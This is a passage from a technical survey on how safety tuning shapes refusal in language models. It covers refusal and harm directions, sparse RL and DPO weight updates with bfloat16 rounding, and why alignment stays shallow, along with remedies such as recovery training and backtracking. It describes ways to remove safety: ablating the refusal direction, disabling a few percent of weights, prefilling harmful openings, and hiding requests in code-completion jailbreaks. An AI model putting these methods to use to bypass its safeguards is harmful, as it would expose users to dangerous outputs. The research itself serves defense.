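| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
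| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Only TruthfulQA scores fell in all five models. Some loss is expected there because its questions cover conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. Removing the direction had almost no effect on the other abilities, so refusal and capability were not much entangled in these models. The single direction may not be the whole mechanism, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal.

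Arditi and colleagues also studied how the direction arises in one small model, Qwen 1.8B. The eight attention heads that contributed most to it normally attended to the harmful request. When the researchers appended text that stopped the model from refusing, these heads attended to that text instead, and their contribution fell. In this example, at least, refusal depended on heads carrying information from the request to the end of the prompt.

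### Recognizing harm and refusing

A chat model's prompt ends with a few template tokens, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last template token, focusing on the model's mistakes. When the model went on to answer a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the template they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. The activations seemed to reflect whether the request was harmful at the end of the request, and whether the model would refuse at the end of the template.

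In Llama-2, a harmfulness direction computed from the end of the request had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction, so the two were almost at right angles. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so they cannot be distinguished by refusal rates alone.

Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", even though "No" here means that the request is harmless. The refusal direction apparently promotes negative, refusal-like words even when they do not refuse the request.

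In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) searched for the components that connect recognition to refusal. Frank's earlier work suggested that this connection must differ between models. In four models, a simple classifier trained on the activations identified politically sensitive questions about China with 94–99% accuracy, even on topics it was not trained on. Yet Qwen2.5-7B answered 94% of the questions with propaganda, while GLM-4-9B answered 88% accurately.

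Frank studied political censorship and the refusal of harmful requests in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. In each model, one attention head in the middle layers appeared to act as a gate that helped start the refusal when it activated on a sensitive prompt, and heads in later layers amplified the signal. Switching off the gate reduced the contribution of five of the six later heads tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma. The gate triggers a wider mechanism, and in Qwen it accounted for less than 1% of the direct contribution to the output.

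When Frank wrote the prompts in a substitution cipher, the gate's measured effect fell by about 70% in Qwen and 99% in the other two models. In Phi, the signal that separates sensitive from ordinary prompts appeared only in layers after the gate. Phi may have decoded the content too late for it to affect the gate, but Frank leaves open whether the later signal reflects the text's meaning at all.

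### Does tuning leave recognition in place?

These studies suggest that models can recognize harm before standard tuning, and that tuning mainly changes how that recognition affects the response. If so, base models should already represent harmful and harmless requests differently.

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 pairs of base and post-trained models with 1 to 27 billion weights. They trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts from what each attention or MLP module adds to the residual stream. Post-training did not make detection systematically more accurate. They also measured how much each module raised the model's preference for refusing words over complying ones, and whether it did so more for harmful prompts. For MLPs, this effect grew after post-training in all 18 pairs. The median share of the positive effect that came from the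 last quarter of layers rose from 23% to 64%.

This fits Zong and colleagues' finding that MLP weights transfer more refusals than attention weights. It is also compatible with Frank's attention gate. When Weng and colleagues altered attention in earlier layers, the preference for refusal changed, and restoring the later MLPs' original outputs undid much of that change. They tested the chat models with a chat template and the base models without one, which complicates the comparison. The increase in MLP strength persisted in the six pairs they compared on identical inputs, though its distribution over layers varied.

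*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) also points to a change in the response. It found that the truthfulness direction is very similar before and after post-training, while the refusal direction differs and transfers poorly from the base model to the tuned one.

The opposite experiment is to weaken refusal and check whether the model still recognizes harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights on ordinary data such as general instructions and mathematics problems, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

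The researchers trained classifiers to detect harm in the original models and applied them unchanged to every new version. At the end of the request, the classifiers retained 97% to 113% of their original separation between harmful and harmless requests, even in a version that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, they retained a median of only 38% in the versions with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others. Separation there fell more in versions whose compliance had risen more.

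Fine-tuning changes activations at the end of the template anyway, because the model computes the first token of its answer there. Cao and colleagues checked this with a classifier for request length, which is unrelated to harm. The classifier also lost separation at that position, keeping 58% of it where refusal had weakened and 72% elsewhere. But the loss of separation for harm tracked the loss of refusal much more closely. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its internal representation of harm.

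The main weakness in this evidence is that a classifier may succeed without detecting harm. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace tested 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and found that a classifier could separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly near the start of pretraining, before the model could have learned what harm is. The classifier was probably responding to differences in vocabulary and sentence structure between the two sets of prompts. Similarly, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), scores along a harm direction measured at the last token of the request mostly reflected which token that was in 71 of 75 pretraining runs.

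Cao and colleagues partly address this. The separation stayed between 90% and 102% of its original size when averaged over all tokens in the request. The results also held for requests matched in length and for requests from other sources. However, their classifiers show what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it.

Steering gives better evidence on that point. Maruyama and Pace took harm directions from different stages of training and added them to the finished Olmo model. Directions from the earliest checkpoints did not control refusal reliably. Those from later in pretraining changed the refusal rate modestly but predictably, and those from after post-training had a much stronger effect. Pretraining therefore seems to build a representation of harm that the finished model uses when it refuses. But the harm direction changed more during supervised fine-tuning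 than at any other stage, so tuning also affects how the model recognizes harm.

Jailbreaks can also interfere with the model's recognition of harm. *HARC* (2026) reports that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction and others suppress the harmfulness direction, before the model has produced any text. This may explain why Jain and colleagues saw jailbreaks that resembled safe inputs, while Zhao and colleagues saw some that the model still represented as harmful. The routing account is therefore a better description of what tuning does than of how jailbreaks succeed.

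### How few components carry refusal

If tuning mostly adds a route from recognition to refusal, a small part of the network might be enough to carry it. According to Yang and colleagues, Wei and colleagues showed in 2024 that disabling about 3% of a model's weights, chosen for their role in safety, can undo its safety training. Arditi and colleagues say this kind of removal can preserve the model's usefulness. The 5% figure for neurons mentioned earlier comes from Chen and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*.

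If transferring the activations of a few neurons into an unsafe model makes it refuse, those neurons are sufficient for refusal, but other neurons missed in the search may also be able to produce it. If disabling a few weights stops a model from refusing, the remaining weights cannot produce refusal on their own, at least for the requests tested. But the disabled weights may include several refusal mechanisms, so their small number does not show that there was only one.

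Frank's results show how a search can go wrong. The gate in Qwen3-8B ranked 149th out of 1,152 attention heads by direct contribution to the output, so a search that kept only the top contributors would have missed it. In Phi-4-mini, switching off the gate alone reduced refusals, as judged by human raters, only from 33 out of 33 to 32. Switching off five heads in the gate's layer left 30 refusals, but switching off ten heads spread over several layers left only 8. Tests of single heads would have suggested that none of them mattered much. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off a large group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29, so the mechanism there must include components outside that group.

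## Sparse weight updates in preference optimization and reinforcement learning

DPO changes each weight only slightly, as Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues found. A separate question is how many weights change at all. Update sparsity is the share of stored weights that are unchanged after a training stage. For a model with n weights that training takes from θ⁰ to θ¹, it is

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0, \theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\|\theta^1 - \theta^0\|_0}{n}$$

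where the numerator counts the weights that differ. If safety training changes only a small share of the weights, it is tempting to conclude that safety must be localized there. That doesn't follow, partly because of how computers round numbers.

### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after preference tuning or reinforcement learning. In their ten main comparisons, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In an additional model trained with ORPO, only 53.2% stayed the same. Even a sparse update can change many weights; DPO left 81.4% of the weights in Tulu 3 8B unchanged but still changed about 1.5 billion.

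These figures depend on what counts as a change. The researchers treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, but they also report results for a much stricter cutoff:

| Model and training method | Unchanged, cutoff 0.00001 | Unchanged, cutoff 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO (preference tuning) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
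| Mistral ORPO beta, ORPO | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Mistral ORPO alpha, ORPO | 53.2% | 50.4% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO (reinforcement learning) | 80.8% | 52.5% |

The looser cutoff, 0.00001, misses real changes in weights smaller than about 0.002, because neighboring stored values there are less than 0.00001 apart. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore used a relative cutoff that detects any change in the stored value. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. For one model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, they found 53.8% of weights unchanged, while Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found 77.4% using the 0.00001 cutoff.

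The training method does not reliably predict sparsity either. Wu and colleagues list a supervised fine-tuned model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and a reinforcement learning model with only 46.5%. Mukherjee and colleagues reversed the usual pattern by changing the data. When they fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers to mathematics problems, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same, compared with fewer than 8% when they used DPO on responses unlike those the model would write. They conclude that sparsity comes mainly from training on text to which the model already assigns high probability.

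They also tested whether a penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps weight changes small, as Lee and colleagues had suggested it does in DPO. In a reinforcement learning run, 69.8% of weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The penalty therefore seems to have little effect on sparsity, though this run did not use DPO.

### Where the changes are

The changed weights are spread through the network. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in nearly every layer and weight matrix, but the normalization layers, which rescale activations, hardly changed. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also rarely changed the first and last matrices, which convert tokens to vectors and back. In the layers between them, the amount of change depended little on depth.

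The updates were also nearly full-rank. The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it can change a matrix's output. In four models trained with preference tuning or reinforcement learning, the average rank of the updates ranged from 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum.

To test whether the unchanged weights matter for training, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model normally and noted which weights changed. They then restarted from the original model and trained only those weights. With DPO, the model from this second run averaged 41.9% on reasoning and mathematics tests, against 40.3% for the normally trained model. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method, the second run produced a model that scored 72.2% on mathematics problems, against 69.8%. The two DPO models matched on 94.0% of their weights, but much of this match was automatic because the second run froze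 the weights that the first had left unchanged.

Separate runs tend to change some of the same weights. When two DPO runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. This might suggest that the starting model contains a special subnetwork for learning.

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, showed that the weights that change in a normal reinforcement learning run are not the only ones that could produce the new behavior. They chose 1% of a model's weights at random, froze the rest, and applied reinforcement learning. They repeated this with 20 random subsets, and nearly all matched or exceeded full training on mathematics or on sorting names, though any two subsets had almost no weights in common. Performance collapsed only when they trained about 0.01%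 of the weights or fewer. The experiments used small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, and training on subsets needed much higher learning rates than full training.

Two runs can also change the same weights without learning the same thing. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models trained on mathematics in separate reinforcement learning runs and found that their updates were almost at right angles in every layer. This is compatible with the overlap between runs, because the updates (1, 1) and (1, −1), for example, change the same two weights but are at right angles.

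### How rounding hides small updates

Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only certain values. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, give the spacing between neighboring values near a weight w:

$$u(w) = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}$$

A stored weight changes only when the accumulated update exceeds about half this spacing, so larger weights need larger updates. The table shows how many steps this takes if every step moves a weight in the same direction by 0.000001, roughly the size of one update at a common learning rate for reinforcement learning.

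| Weight | Spacing between stored values | Update needed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.5 | 0.0039 | 0.002 | about 1,950 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 0.00024 | about 240 |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 0.00003 | about 30 |

If the updates instead went up or down at random, they would mostly cancel, and the weight of 0.01 would typically need about 900 steps to change.

Training software often keeps the weights in 32-bit precision (float32) and rounds a copy to the less precise bfloat16 format to run the model. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that at each step about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. The small updates remain in the float32 weights and may add up until they change the rounded ones. A whole training run therefore changes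 many more of the rounded weights than a single step does.

Three experiments show how much the sparsity depends on these details:

- Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their reinforcement learning runs entirely in float32. The models performed the same, but the sparsity disappeared.
- Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, so that more updates exceeded the threshold. The sparsity largely disappeared.
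- Wang and Wang (2026), in *Draw Once*, changed the rounding rule. With ordinary rounding, 0.51% of the bfloat16 weights changed per step. With random rounding, where a value closer to the upper neighbor is more likely to round up, 7.67% did.

### What determines which weights change

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes updates look sparse, but argue that it cannot be the whole explanation, because their software accumulates updates in float32. They propose a Three-Gate account:

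1. **A limit on each step.** Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and shifts their probabilities only slightly. This limits the KL divergence between the model before and after a step, and so limits how far the weights move.
2. **Model geometry.** The structure of the pretrained weights steers these small changes away from each matrix's principal directions, the ones along which it acts most strongly.
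3. **Precision.** Rounding to bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, so the update appears sparse.

To test the second step, they rearranged the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes, for example by rotating the output of one matrix and adjusting the next matrix to undo the rotation. They then compared which weights changed during training in this model and in the original. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others, so the starting weights influence where changes appear. But rearranging a layer also changes which positions hold small weights, which need the smallest updates to change visibly, so the test does not separate the effect of geometry from that of rounding.

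The researchers also trained only some of the weights. Progress was slowest when they trained the half most important to the principal directions. When they trained the other half and the smallest weights, which together made up about 70% of the total, the results were close to full training. This is better evidence that where the updates occur matters for learning, although large weights also need larger updates before their stored bfloat16 values change.

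Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, offer another explanation, based on how sensitive the model's answers are to each weight:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right], \qquad |g_i| \le C\sqrt{F_i}$$

The Fisher value F of weight i is large if a small change in the weight strongly affects the probability of the model's own answers. The expected gradient g cannot exceed the square root of F times a factor C, which depends on the training signal. Weights with low Fisher values therefore have small gradients unless C is large. The researchers suggest that Fisher values are low when a model trains on its own answers because many weights affect all the likely next tokens in much the same way. For example, a change that makes "tea"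 and "coffee" more likely by the same amount has little effect on which one the model chooses.

Training only the 0.1% of weights with the highest Fisher values in Qwen3-1.7B-Base recovered 85% of the improvement from full training on mathematics. Random subsets of the same size did much worse, whereas Adewuyi and colleagues had found that random subsets of 0.1% came close to full training. They searched for the best learning rate at each subset size, which may explain part of the difference. Some subsets can be better than others without any one of them being necessary.

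A small gradient does not always produce a small update, because the most common optimizers, Adam and its variant AdamW, rescale the gradient separately for each weight. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with SGD, a simpler optimizer without this rescaling. SGD changed 0.02% to 0.46% of the weights, while AdamW changed about 8% to 13% in the Qwen models. The two performed about equally well on mathematics. SGD's updates also had a much lower effective rank, so reinforcement learning does not always produce nearly full-rank updates like the earlier ones.

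The same experiments suggest why supervised fine-tuning changes more weights. In supervised fine-tuning, each new gradient pointed in almost the same direction as the accumulated earlier ones (cosine similarity 0.997). In reinforcement learning, the similarity was −0.007, so successive updates would tend to cancel. Supervised fine-tuning also usually has a higher learning rate. Update sparsity therefore seems to reflect mostly how far weights have moved relative to their size, and much less what the model has learned.

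### Sparse updates and localized behavior

Update sparsity counts changed weights, while localization concerns how few components a behavior depends on. Simple matrix updates show that the two can come apart. Suppose that a matrix W has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million weights, and turns an input x into Wx. Consider two possible updates:

$$\Delta W = \varepsilon I \;\Rightarrow\; \Delta W x = \varepsilon x, \qquad\qquad \Delta W = u v^\top \;\Rightarrow\; \Delta W x = (v^\top x)\,u$$

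The first adds a small number ε to each weight on the diagonal. It changes only 0.02% of the weights but affects the output for every non-zero input, in whatever direction that input points. The second can change all 16.8 million weights, but it only ever adds some amount of one direction, u, to the output. If this second update is what makes a model refuse, removing u from the matrix's output cancels it completely. A dense update can thus install a single removable direction, while a sparse one can change behavior everywhere. (LoRA, a training method that restricts updates to a low rank, comes up in a later section on the costs of safety.)

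Many weight updates that are each too small to survive rounding can together greatly improve a model. Gao and Gao applied one step of reinforcement learning and tested the model on 64 logic puzzles. In float32, its accuracy rose from 17% to 84%, while the version rounded to bfloat16 stayed at 19% over three steps. After longer training, the float32 copy sometimes scored 12 to 50 points lower than the rounded one. A safety test of one copy may therefore not apply to the other.

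None of these ten studies measured refusal or attack success, so training a model to refuse may not produce the same pattern. Miahi and Belilovsky tested models only on mathematics, as did Zhang and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and the 2026 paper by Mukherjee and colleagues tested mathematics and coding. The others used reasoning problems, puzzles, games, science questions, tool use or robotics, often alongside mathematics. Zhu and colleagues also examined Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO and after SimPO, another preference method, but looked only at the weights.

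The studies that measured safety behavior give little reason to equate sparse updates with localized safety. Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction after either kind of training. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nguyen and colleagues found refusal more spread out after ORPO than after supervised fine-tuning, the opposite of what we would expect if ORPO made sparser updates and sparser updates localized refusal. However, neither study counted changed weights, and Nguyen and colleagues started from base models, where preference tuning may produce a dense update.

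Sparse updates do not guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on new tasks and measured how much they forgot. In a small image classifier, the KL divergence between the original and trained models' outputs on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In language models with 3 billion weights, the KL divergence explained 71%.

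SimPO also caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning in these tests, although Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that four SimPO models had 76% to 91% of their weights unchanged. If refusal is like the abilities in these tests, how much of it survives later fine-tuning will depend more on how far the model's answers shift than on how many weights change.

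## Training safety beyond the first output tokens

Ordinary safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi and colleagues measured the per-token KL divergence between safety-trained and base models on harmful answers to 330 test requests. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. After those tokens, the safety-trained model continues a harmful answer much as the base model would.

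This is why a refusal opening made even the Llama-2 base model mostly safe, while a harmful opening got past safety training. The refusal opening also worked on the base version of Gemma-7B, cutting the rate of harmful answers from 85.4% to 1.0%. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, most of the effect of a harmful opening came from its first few tokens. Attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time with five tokens supplied and 57.0% with 40.

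A model can look safe in this way because the probability of a harmful answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In an extreme case, training lowers the first of these to 0 and leaves the others at 1. The model then never produces the answer on its own, but always completes it if someone supplies the first token.

### Why training concentrates on the first tokens

One reason is that people who write example refusals for training data have no need to begin a response with harmful instructions and then refuse, as Qi and colleagues point out. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes it for continuing one. Preference data may add to the problem, because what distinguishes the better response is often concentrated in the early tokens, according to *Shallow Preference Signals*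 by Qi, Qiu and colleagues.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Once a response has begun as a refusal, even a base model predicts that it will continue as one. Tokens the model already predicts with high probability produce small gradients, so training on a complete refusal mostly teaches its first few tokens. The researchers prove that if the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions there is at most proportional to √ε. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, however, the average probability rose sharply after the first tokens, but only to around 0.5. At that level the bound no longer restricts the gradient, so the theorem helps explain why later tokens produce smaller gradients, but not how much smaller they are in these models.

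Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyzes training that reduces the expected harm of a model's own responses. Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first t tokens. Position t then contributes this much to the gradient:

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance is zero if the choice of token t makes no difference to the expected harm. Suppose that responses starting with "Sorry" have an expected harm of 0 and those starting with "Sure" have 0.9. The first token makes a large difference, so training pushes the model towards "Sorry". But if every second token after "Sure" leaves the expected harm at 0.9, the second position provides no training signal, and the model doesn't learn to switch to a refusal there. This result depends on harm being settled early,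 because a model that already switches to a refusal sometimes would still get some signal at later positions.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that gradients also weaken with position because later tokens depend on longer contexts and influence fewer predictions. They offer less formal support for this, but they measured the same decline in Llama-3.1-8B, where divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at early positions to 0.5 at late ones. The tokens that the base model still favored more than the safety-trained model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Penalizing such tokens during generation cut attack success from 47.5% to 0.2% when the researchers supplied four tokens of a harmful answer.

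On any of these accounts, more refusals of the usual kind would do little to teach a model to recover.

### Training on answers that start badly

The first remedy from Qi and colleagues is to train on harmful beginnings followed by refusals. Each example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model sees the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal:

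$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term applies only to the refusal, so the model does not learn to write the harmful beginning. The second term uses ordinary requests x′ with the original model's answers y′, which helps preserve the model's usual behavior.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 such examples and α = 0.2. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. Attack success fell in every test:

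| Test on the 330 harmful requests | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Even a small chance of recovery matters because it recurs at every token. Suppose that a model writing a harmful answer has a 2% chance of turning to a refusal at each token. The harmful answer survives 100 tokens with probability

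$$(1 - 0.02)^{100} \approx 0.13$$

With no chance of recovery after the opening, it survives with probability 1.

Young derives how a training penalty for failing to recover would create such a chance. If the base model recovers with probability p₀ at some position, a penalty of strength β raises this to

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \beta\right)$$

With p₀ = 0.1%, the probability that a harmful answer continues for 100 tokens without recovery is 0.90. A penalty of β = 3 raises the chance of recovery to about 2% per token, which lowers that probability to roughly the 0.13 above.

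The calculation assumes that the chance of recovery stays constant and that the model writes all 100 tokens itself. If the model had learned to recover only within the first 100 tokens and someone supplied all of them, it would have no opportunity to recover.

Recovery is also less reliable in situations unlike those in training. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful openings followed by refusals. Attacks then succeeded 3.8% to 20.9% of the time when they supplied harmful openings of various lengths, but 18.4% to 34.3% of the time when harmful text interrupted a refusal partway through. Training on such interruptions instead lowered the success rate of interruption attacks to between 2.7% and 5.9%.

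Xie and colleagues also use harmful openings in DeepRefusal, a method covered in a later section.

### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

The second remedy from Qi and colleagues leaves safety concentrated in the opening and tries to preserve it there. When they fine-tuned a safety-trained model on harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. They therefore designed a fine-tuning loss that limits how far each token's probability can move from its value in the safety-trained model:

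$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\, d_t\right), \qquad d_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The gradient at each token is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by 2σ(−β_t d_t). This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more probable, with a larger β_t making it shrink faster. Once the token is about 2.7 times as probable as it was at the start (d_t = 1), the factor is 0.24 for β_t = 2 but still 0.95 for β_t = 0.1. The researchers set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for the rest.

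After fine-tuning on harmful examples, attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 4.6% of the time with this loss and 88.9% with the ordinary one. After fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries, the rates were 3.2% and 23.4%. The model trained with this loss learned to summarize nearly as well (a score of 50.1 against 51.7), though the gap was larger on arithmetic problems (37.4% correct against 41.7%).

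These results support the view that the original model's safety depends heavily on the first few tokens of its output. The loss would mainly help a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, because the company controls the training. Someone who has the weights can avoid it by training with an ordinary loss.

### A refusal target at every position

A recovery example contains only one switch from harmful text to a refusal. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, add a second term that trains the switch at every position of the harmful answer. They call the method decoupled refusal training, or DeRTa:

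$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k})\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{“sorry”} \mid x, h_{<t})\Big]$$

A harmful answer of 200 tokens thus provides 200 places at which the model learns to start a refusal.

Most of the improvement came from this second, per-position term. The researchers trained Llama-3-70B, a much larger model than most in this field, and tested it with four attacks that change only the prompt. On average, the attacks succeeded 63.6% of the time after ordinary safety training and 55.8% after training with harmful openings. The per-position term alone reduced the average to 17.6%, and combining it with harmful openings reduced it to 11.8%.

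The difference was especially large for an attack that hides the harmful request in a code-completion task. The attack succeeded 86.0% of the time after ordinary training, 88.0% with harmful openings and 28.0% with the per-position term. The harmful request becomes apparent only as the model completes the code, so the start of the response is too early to decide whether to refuse. With the per-position term, 22.3% of responses contained a refusal word after the 30th token.

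DPO on the same safe and harmful answers did not help against the code attack, so showing a model harmful answers is not enough. Explicitly teaching it to switch to refusal also seems to matter.

### Discarding a bad start

When a model starts a harmful answer and then refuses, the harmful beginning stays in the answer. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) address this in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* by giving the model a special reset token. When the model produces this token, the software shows the user only the text that follows it. The model can still read the earlier text, which may help it write a safer replacement.

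The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to follow an unsafe beginning with the reset token and a safe answer. They then applied DPO with two kinds of pairs:

- When an answer starts unsafely, the better response resets and continues safely, and the worse one completes the unsafe answer.
- When an answer starts safely, the better response continues, and the worse one resets and becomes unsafe. These pairs discourage needless resets.

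Backtracking did little to reduce unsafe answers without the DPO stage. After supervised fine-tuning alone, Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of 1,033 safety prompts and gave unsafe answers to 4.8%, compared with 5.3% without backtracking. After DPO, it reset on 49.9% of the prompts and gave unsafe answers to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for ordinary DPO. The success rate of attacks that prefill the response fell from 85.0% to 2.6%.

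When the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt, backtracking also reduced the share of prompts with at least one unsafe answer from 66% to 16%. It was less effective against an attack that uses long prompts unlike anything in the training data, which still succeeded 37.0% of the time. The protection also works only if attackers cannot interfere with the reset token, so it suits a hosted service better than a model whose weights anyone can download.

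Later methods discard less of the generated text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that throwing away pages of text because of one toxic sentence is wasteful, and has the model go back to the faulty passage and replace it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs the type of violation and how far to go back.

### Ordering preference data by difficulty

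Preference tuning can also affect later tokens without using harmful openings. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, keep the DPO loss but train on easy pairs before hard ones. They measure a pair's difficulty by comparing its safe and unsafe responses with the model's own answer to the request before training. The pair is easier the closer that answer is in meaning to the safe response relative to the unsafe one.

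Training has three stages, each with harder pairs than the last. Each stage introduces its harder pairs gradually. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model.

To see how deep the effect goes, the researchers measured how much training suppressed each token y_t of an unsafe response:

$$\delta(t) = \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

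Across three models with 8 to 9 billion weights, mean suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. A value of 3.3 means training made a token about 27 times less probable, and 9.0 means about 8,100 times. With the curriculum, attack success on prefilled responses fell from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 34.2% to 15.3% for Yi-1.5-9B, and from 41.6% to 29.1% for Llama-3-8B.

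This may be partly because DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin m grows. Changing the reference model resets the margin to 0, so each stage can move the model further. But a method that changed the reference and shuffled the pairs within each stage reached only 43.0% on Qwen3-8B, so ordering the pairs within each stage seems to help too. The main experiments used LoRA to train models whose refusal behavior others had already removed, so the result may not carry over to full training of a base model.

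### Does the model already recognize harm late in a response?

A model may internally represent that its answer has become harmful and still continue it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Any-Depth Alignment* by inserting, partway through a response, the template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. A linear classifier on the activations at the inserted tokens distinguished harmful from harmless responses with more than 99.5% accuracy in several model families. Activations at the last token of the response separated the two much less well.

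Inserting the template tokens also made models refuse more often. When the researchers supplied 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the original Gemma-2-9B chat model refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four test sets. The insertion raised this to between 79.2% and 93.6% with no further training. A version of the model trained on recovery examples refused only 47.0% to 61.3% without the insertion. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused fewer than 25% of requests after 100 harmful tokens without the insertion, but more than 95% after 500 harmful tokens with it.

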